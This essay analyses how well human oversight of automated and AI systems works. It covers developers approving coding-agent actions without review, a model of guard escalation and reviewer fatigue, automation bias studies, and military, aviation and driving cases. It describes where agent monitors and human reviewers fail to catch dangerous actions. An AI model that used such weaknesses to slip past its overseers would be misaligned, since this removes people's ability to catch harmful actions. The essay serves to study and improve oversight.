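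Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

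However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent had changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey relies on developers' own accounts and cannot establish cause.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default, though people may well overstate their care in such surveys. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

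Most of these practitioners try to ration their attention. About 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they did not expect. This is sensible if the dangerous requests look dangerous. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

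An approval prompt may not contain the information a careful reader needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Such a prompt might show a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. Paying more attention to it would not have helped, because it gave the user no basis for judging the request. The reports cover cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often review succeeds.

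Many experienced users stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of usage records from February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

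Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users thus move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

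The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. The most common reason Anthropic lists, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive, at 17 percent. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the leading reasons. Similarly, 65 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

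So the records show that experienced users are paying some attention, unlike many of the testers who clicked "approve". But the records do not show that these users would catch a rare and dangerous command. A supervisor has many minutes to notice that an agent is solving the wrong problem, whereas a destructive command can finish before anyone has read it.

### When more escalations catch fewer dangers

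If reviewing many requests makes people worse at reviewing, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) models this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, software called a guard assigns a risk score to each action an agent proposes. The guard allows actions that score below a chosen threshold and escalates the rest to a person.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A selective guard escalates 50, including eight of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 90 percent of those, or about seven. A guard that escalates everything puts all ten in front of the reviewer, but by then the reviewer is catching only 25 percent, or two or three. These numbers are invented, but the general rule is simple. The number of dangers caught is

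dangers escalated × share of those that the reviewer catches

Escalating more helps only while the first factor grows proportionally faster than the second one shrinks.

Turan describes the reviewer's decline with a formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a danger is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th, where it stays. Turan applied this to 125 actions that an AI model and a set of fixed rules had scored for risk. Dangers can get through either because the guard doesn't escalate them or because the tired reviewer approves them.

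| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. In Turan's analysis without fatigue, which counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a needless escalation, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. An organization that assumes its reviewers don't tire will therefore escalate too many decisions to them.

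Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not measured in real people. The set of actions is also small, and it is unusual because Turan chose hard cases and labeled two-thirds of them as dangerous or in need of approval. The labels are open to dispute too. Three AI reviewers with different instructions, standing in for human reviewers, reached an agreement score of only 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

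Anthropic's experiment offers a rough check on the curve. Its testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands at the start, far below the 100 percent for Turan's reviewer, and their rate fell to about 5 percent. If fatigue caused the whole drop, a policy that tired reviewers this much would have to show them more than three times as many dangerous commands for them to catch the same number.

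The model also depends on how well the guard can rank actions. If the guard's scores were no better than chance, escalating everything would be the safest policy, because each extra review would still have at least a 20 percent chance of catching the action if it was dangerous. Escalating less is safer only when the guard can pick out the harmless actions. An organization that wants to send its reviewers fewer requests must first find out how often the guard lets a dangerous action through, and it cannot learn that from the requests the guard escalated.

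## Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A reviewer who reads every request must also judge each one correctly, which is the second condition for a successful intervention. By then the machine has usually produced an answer, such as a warning, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give it.

Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, sometimes even with better evidence visible. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment even when the machine has proved more reliable.

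Errors of omission overlap with complacency, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably. Errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, need a further explanation. The person has already noticed the advice, so an alarm or an eye-tracking camera won't help.

### False warnings in the cockpit

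Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simple flight simulation and watched a set of gauges for events that required a response. Some also had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally failed.

Students with the aid responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid responded to 97 percent of the same events, so the gauges were easy enough to read. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

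Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found much the same in airline pilots a year earlier. In a simulator, they displayed a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments indicated a healthy engine. All of the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on the use of AI in nuclear regulation, reports that some had said they would not do this based on a false automated alert. Afterward, about two-thirds of the pilots remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

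Shutting down the engine may have been a reasonable precaution. An airliner can fly on one engine, while an engine fire can destroy it, so acting on a false warning is usually less dangerous than ignoring a real one. But caution doesn't explain the false memories, or why pilots acted against a standard they had set for themselves.

Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The experimenters tried to create this feeling by telling some pilots they would have to justify their performance, but this made no significant difference. So employers may not be able to get operators to check carefully just by telling them they are responsible.

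### Answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. To measure it, they gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

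In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its advice was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

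That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, and it is still large. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its advice was wrong.

Yet people did slightly better with this unreliable chatbot than without it, solving about 51 percent of the puzzles (the average of 71.0 and 31.5). If their behavior stayed the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy, they would benefit from any chatbot that was right more than 36 percent of the time. But with one that was right 90 percent of the time, they would solve only about 67 percent of the puzzles, largely because they would often not consult it, even though they believed the chatbot too readily once they had asked it.

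A second experiment tested whether time pressure makes people more gullible. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. The table shows how often people in both experiments followed the chatbot's advice after consulting it.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
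|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |

The last column shows how well people told right advice from wrong, on a scale where 100 means they always could. Even the best result is poor. Hurried people followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time, but they followed right advice less often. The change in the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. Some hurried people may also have run out of time before entering the chatbot's answer.

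In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This improved accuracy, but wrong advice still lowered it.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), the school's arm for training managers, describes the research as support for a third mode of thinking as influential as intuition and deliberation. Seven trick puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The participants were also asking for help, whereas an overseer's job is to check. The experiments show how little scrutiny people apply when nobody has told them to look for errors, and a good overseer should apply more.

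### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians, despite their training. In a trial that Stein describes, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with the help of an AI model (not a chatbot). Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explaining the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce this loss.

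If the biased model is representative of wrong advice in general, the clinicians would benefit only from a model that was right at least 72 percent of the time, or about 80 percent using the lower estimate of the gain. Shaw and Nave's participants needed advice to be right only 36 percent of the time, because they got more than half of the puzzles wrong by themselves and good advice helped them a great deal. Competent people gain less from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, so a model accurate enough to help the public may not help an expert.

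In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got sound recommendations, and the other got deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score was about 85 percent with sound advice and 73 percent with the partly wrong advice, a gap that widened to 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

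In this trial, doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI still missed many errors. The trial had no group of doctors working alone, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice made them perform worse than they would have without advice. Advice from such models can also help. Stein cites a trial on chest pain in which GPT-4's help raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another. A doctor who ignored the model to avoid its mistakes would have missed those gains.

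In several controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after receiving automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In the reviews that Stein cites, experts were less likely than novices to be misled, but some still were.

### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

Military operators face this problem when they decide whether to accept a machine's identification of a target. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested this kind of decision on 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

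In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested in some rounds and still in training in others, and they randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could worsen an operator's judgment.

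In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases and the public in 11.6 percent. (A summary table gives rates of 14 and 23 percent, roughly twice as high but with a similar relative gap.) The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the public barely distinguished between the two.

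Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust matched the adviser's reliability more closely. The cadets' sensitivity to testing supports this, but their lower rate of switching has a simpler explanation, which is that they were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 percent, when guessing would have given about 50. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system, so more switching among the public is not in itself a sign of bias. The labels also did not predict which advice was right, so the cadets' attention to them was sensible but could not have improved their results.

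The comparison also raises doubts about how much of this behavior is specific to machines. The public changed their answers in 12.1 percent of cases after advice from an algorithm and 11.1 percent after advice from a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. The source of the advice did make a significant difference in the full survey, but some of what researchers call automation bias may still be an ordinary willingness to believe a confident adviser, whether human or machine.

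A much smaller experiment studied the same problem in a simulated nuclear crisis. In it, 113 people faced a series of imaginary confrontations with North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. In the last one, the early-warning data looked fairly harmless, but for two of the three groups an AI system estimated a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended striking first. Among people who had seen the AI perform well in earlier rounds, 31.4 percent launched a strike, compared with 9.1 percent of those who had seen it make an obvious mistake and 8.8 percent of those without an AI adviser.

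Each group had only a few dozen people, most participants had no relevant expertise, and the result comes from a single scenario. No group received the same advice from a human. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of what a real commander would do. The most interesting result is that people who saw the AI make one mistake were no more likely to launch than people without the AI. Losing trust in the AI helped here because its final recommendation was bad, but the same reaction could do harm after a mistake by a system that is usually right.

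### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, named the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. In its experiments, people chose whether to bet money on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not watched it. This was true even of those who had seen the model do better than the human forecaster.

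People seem to forgive such mistakes more easily in themselves or other people than in automated systems. Romeo and Conti likewise report that a system's failures, particularly the first, can badly damage users' trust. One failure is weak evidence about a system that makes thousands of decisions, but it is memorable, and an operator may not have seen the successes.

In some jobs, the right decision is to leave the controls alone. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, a computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, quotes the Navy flight manual's instruction to "remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch.

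Overseers have reason to worry more about wrongly overriding a system than about wrongly accepting its advice. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. An operator who wrongly overrides the system has visibly acted, while one who accepts its wrong recommendation can at least say that they followed the system. Operators may therefore accept bad advice without much faith in it, a mistake that a questionnaire about trust would not predict.

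### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that the batteries had human operators in the loop.

An analysis that Stein cites blames unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets. It attributes that trust to the organization's culture and to training that put too little emphasis on checking the classification independently. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

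This makes the operators' decision an error of commission, but their training encouraged it. The Army had prepared them for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that hesitated might die. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and that some 60 Patriot units were in the field, so units could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a system that misclassified only one in a million of those detections would probably have made several mistakes.

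How much crews should have trusted the Patriot therefore depended on the setting as well as the machine. In a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly planes, a warning would probably have been right. The same warning was much more doubtful in Iraq, where the base rate of enemy missiles was much lower. Crews would have needed to know this and adjust for it without any reminder on the screen.

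### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system collected and displayed data on nearby aircraft, and the Navy's inquiry later compared recordings of that data with what the crew remembered.

According to the recordings, the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. One operator had picked up a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport that Flight 655 had just left. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit that identification.

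Kahn and colleagues use the case to show how harmful algorithm aversion can be, saying that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected this output. The recordings indicate instead that Aegis supplied data from which the crew could have worked out that the plane was probably civilian, but they misread it. There is little sign that they distrusted the system, and they seem to have believed that their instruments supported their judgment.

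So the *Vincennes* case fits neither label very well. A crew with perfectly calibrated trust in Aegis could have made the same mistake, because they would have trusted a reading they had misread. The display made this easier to do because it did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle.

The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases make it hard to write a simple rule for operators. A rule to trust the system might have saved Flight 655 if the crew had read the system correctly, but a similar rule helped to destroy the Tornado.

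### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the warning was false and that an analyst had prepared the report with AI's help.

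Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, and discovered both the use of AI and the mistake.

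CNN's sources were anonymous. Four said that the military had moved toward intercepting the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. The two are easy to confuse when a person sends out a chatbot's conclusion as their own.

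The analyst's mistake looks like a serious case of automation bias. An accusation that could lead to an armed confrontation with China needed to be checked against evidence from a source that would not fail in the same way. Asking an AI tool to rewrite the findings made them look more reliable without checking them.

The people who received the report are harder to criticize on these grounds. They thought it was an ordinary intelligence report and gave it the trust that such reports usually deserve. They couldn't adjust for a chatbot's weaknesses because the standard format didn't show that a chatbot was involved, much as an uninformative approval prompt leaves a developer with nothing to judge. More readers would not necessarily have helped. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated system had failed to flag.

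However, people did catch the error before anyone boarded the ship. Someone reconsidered a plan that was already under way, looked at the evidence behind it and correctly judged that it was unsound. The machine would not have done this by itself. Supporters of human oversight say people are there to do exactly this, and this intervention should count as a success.

It is unclear how much confidence one success should inspire. The consequences of boarding a Chinese ship were obvious, which probably made people more likely to double-check. A false report about a small boat or a warehouse might not have been caught. Errors that nobody catches also tend to stay out of the news, so this case doesn't show how often they occur. One of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated incident.

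Several veteran intelligence officials worry that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, trust them too readily. But the West Point cadets, who had more experience with AI than the public sample, were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than humans. Their training may explain the difference, since being familiar with a tool is not the same as being taught its weaknesses. Officials also said that the government had no single standard for checking AI-generated information before acting on it, so even a cautious analyst might not have known what to check.

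### Whether people trust machines too much

People's trust in a machine often fails to match its reliability, and it can be too high or too low. Romeo and Conti describe overreliance and underreliance as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust, which fits the evidence better than the claim that people simply trust machines too much. That claim fits the simulated cockpits, the Patriot batteries and the analyst's report, but not the people who bet against a better forecaster or those who left a chatbot unused on nearly half of the puzzles.

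Even well-calibrated trust would not be enough for oversight, because it reflects how often the machine is right overall, while an overseer has to recognize the particular cases where the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine and a person each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The machine is right 99 percent of the time and the person 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. On average, their answers compare as follows.

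| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 891 | 99 |
| Machine wrong | 9 | 1 |

Suppose a person and a machine disagree 108 times, the machine is right in 99 of those cases, and both are wrong in one case where they agree. The person will make ten errors by always deferring to the machine and 100 by always following their own judgment. If all errors are equally bad, deferring is much better, but it means accepting every wrong answer the machine gives. An experimenter who tested a person who always defers only on the machine's mistakes would find complete automation bias.

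To do better than the machine, the person has to tell the nine cases from the 99. Disagreement alone is poor evidence that the machine is wrong, since the machine is right 11 times as often as the person when they disagree. The person needs information that the machine lacked or misused, such as the original cargo manifest or a gauge that contradicts the warning. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was harder to verify. This is a problem when people adopt a system because it can handle more data than anyone could check.

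Telling the person to be more skeptical of the machine in general would lead them to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. This is worthwhile only when accepting wrong advice would do far more harm than rejecting right advice.

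## Whether there is enough time

Checking a machine's answer against other evidence takes time, and a person who would have reached the right judgment may reach it too late. The time budget is the period between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention still works. Four steps have to fit into it:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ B

The last useful moment to intervene usually comes before the disaster. Suppose a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour is seven seconds from a stopped truck. The car needs about 55 meters to stop under hard braking, a distance it covers in two seconds at that speed, so the driver has a time budget B of five seconds to start braking. In a nuclear alert, B is minutes, and for a planned air strike it may be weeks.

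Understanding the problem is usually the slowest part of intervening. People react quickly to a clear signal. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. Those drivers knew what the sign meant and what to do. Someone facing an unfamiliar fault has to work out which of several possible causes explains it, often without up-to-date knowledge of what the machine was doing. At Knight Capital, the unintended trading went on for 45 minutes while technicians looked for the cause. People can skip the diagnosis only if some action, such as pausing the machine, is safe whatever the cause.

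### Taking over from an automated car

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 experiments on how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. They measured the time from the alert or the hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The experiments had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average times, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

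Drivers take longer to intervene when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite compared the most common time budgets. Driving researchers usually measure a time budget up to the collision or the point where the automation stops working.

| Time budget (seconds) | Average takeover time (seconds) | Time left over (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
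| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

The 2.72-second figure is therefore not a fixed human limit, and a car maker can't conclude from it that three seconds' warning is enough. Drivers given three seconds' warning respond sooner, but drivers given more time tend to take over better. According to one of the earlier reviews, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds seemed adequate.

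Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. A real emergency may be the first one a driver has faced, so averages that include practiced participants are probably too optimistic. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator may expect something to happen, which would make them faster, but they are in no danger, which could make them slower.

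The average takeover time also doesn't show how many drivers would be too slow. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some drivers take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow the skewed (log-normal) curve common for reaction times. A driver who took the average time to respond to the stopped truck would have two seconds to spare, but about one driver in 11 would need more than the five seconds available.

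A driver who has taken the wheel may not have the car under control yet. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with sharper changes of speed and direction, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies could cause both the fast takeovers and the rough driving, so haste may not be to blame. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, mentions Stanford research in which drivers who resumed control needed a measurable period to readapt before they could steer safely.

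Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, lists trust, fatigue and alcohol among the influences on control after a takeover, but not among the main influences on takeover time. A tired driver may take the wheel as quickly as a rested one and then drive worse, and an experiment that measured only takeover time would not show this.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots often have more time than drivers, but they may need it to diagnose a more complicated fault. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air off Indonesia in October 2018 and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. This activated MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse each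 movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. To stop it permanently, they had to set two cutout switches and adjust the stabilizer by hand.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing concluded that pilots could handle such a failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed these assumptions and also called for "immediate" action without specifying a number of seconds. Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

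Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but its engineers simulated only the movement of the stabilizer, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to recognize the stabilizer problem among other warnings that the simulator pilots never faced.

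The Lion Air crew had minutes to respond. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push, though the last few only partly, but they did not set the cutout switches. The day before, another crew had flown the same plane with the same fault. After several pushes they noticed the pattern, and the captain set the switches and landed safely. Diagnosis, rather than reaction speed, can explain why only the earlier flight landed safely.

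After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and instructing pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches soon after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, and then apparently set them. By then the stabilizer was already forcing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric controls were working again, which suggests that someone had moved the switches back. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. The crew seems to have identified the right procedure fairly quickly, but the earlier pushes had made the plane harder to recover.

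The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for testing how pilots will respond. It also recommended displays that tell pilots which action to take first. The board compared the 737 MAX crashes to that of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the cause. An assumed response time is a prediction about people, so manufacturers should test it on crews who face all the alerts a failure would trigger.

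### A thousand targets in a day

Military commanders, unlike pilots responding to a fault, partly control their own deadlines, because they choose how many decisions to make each day. The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets and weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this number of strikes as ten times what was possible before Maven.

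A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. This doesn't mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to consider a target, because reviewers can work in parallel and can start before the war does. If they keep pace with the strikes, the number of reviewers at work at any moment must be

reviewers = targets per day × minutes per review / 1,440

since a day has 1,440 minutes. Giving each of 1,000 targets 30 minutes would take about 21 reviewers around the clock, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A two-hour review would take 250 people. The first day was also exceptional. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026). At that average pace, about seven reviewers at a time could give each target half an hour.

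Those numbers are small compared with the labor that Maven saves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Even if Maven saves much less labor in a real war, a military that uses it can probably find 63 reviewers. The time available for review therefore depends partly on how many reviewers the military chooses to assign. Adding reviewers won't always be enough, because good reviewers need training and a mobile missile launcher may leave before they finish.

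The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had removed about 90 percent of the staff on several Pentagon teams that assess risks to civilians. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken ten people a little over a week and one person about three months.

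### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by mid-October, and officials planned to hold them until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

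These officials agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

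Commanders may also have had a more direct warning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency".

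Analysts had been updating the records but did not finish before the war. They dealt with mobile and more threatening targets first, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), another summary of CNN's report. That order is sensible when time is short, because a launcher may move. But reviewers can check a building months in advance because it stays in place. At least six years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, so the military had plenty of time to correct this record. Time became short only when the administration demanded a massive opening attack and planners rushed to finish the list.

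The planners had a military reason to hurry, since they wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before those forces could respond. Holding back every target with an outdated record might have weakened the attack considerably, but it would have been weakened less if they had held back only those at fixed sites that posed little immediate threat.

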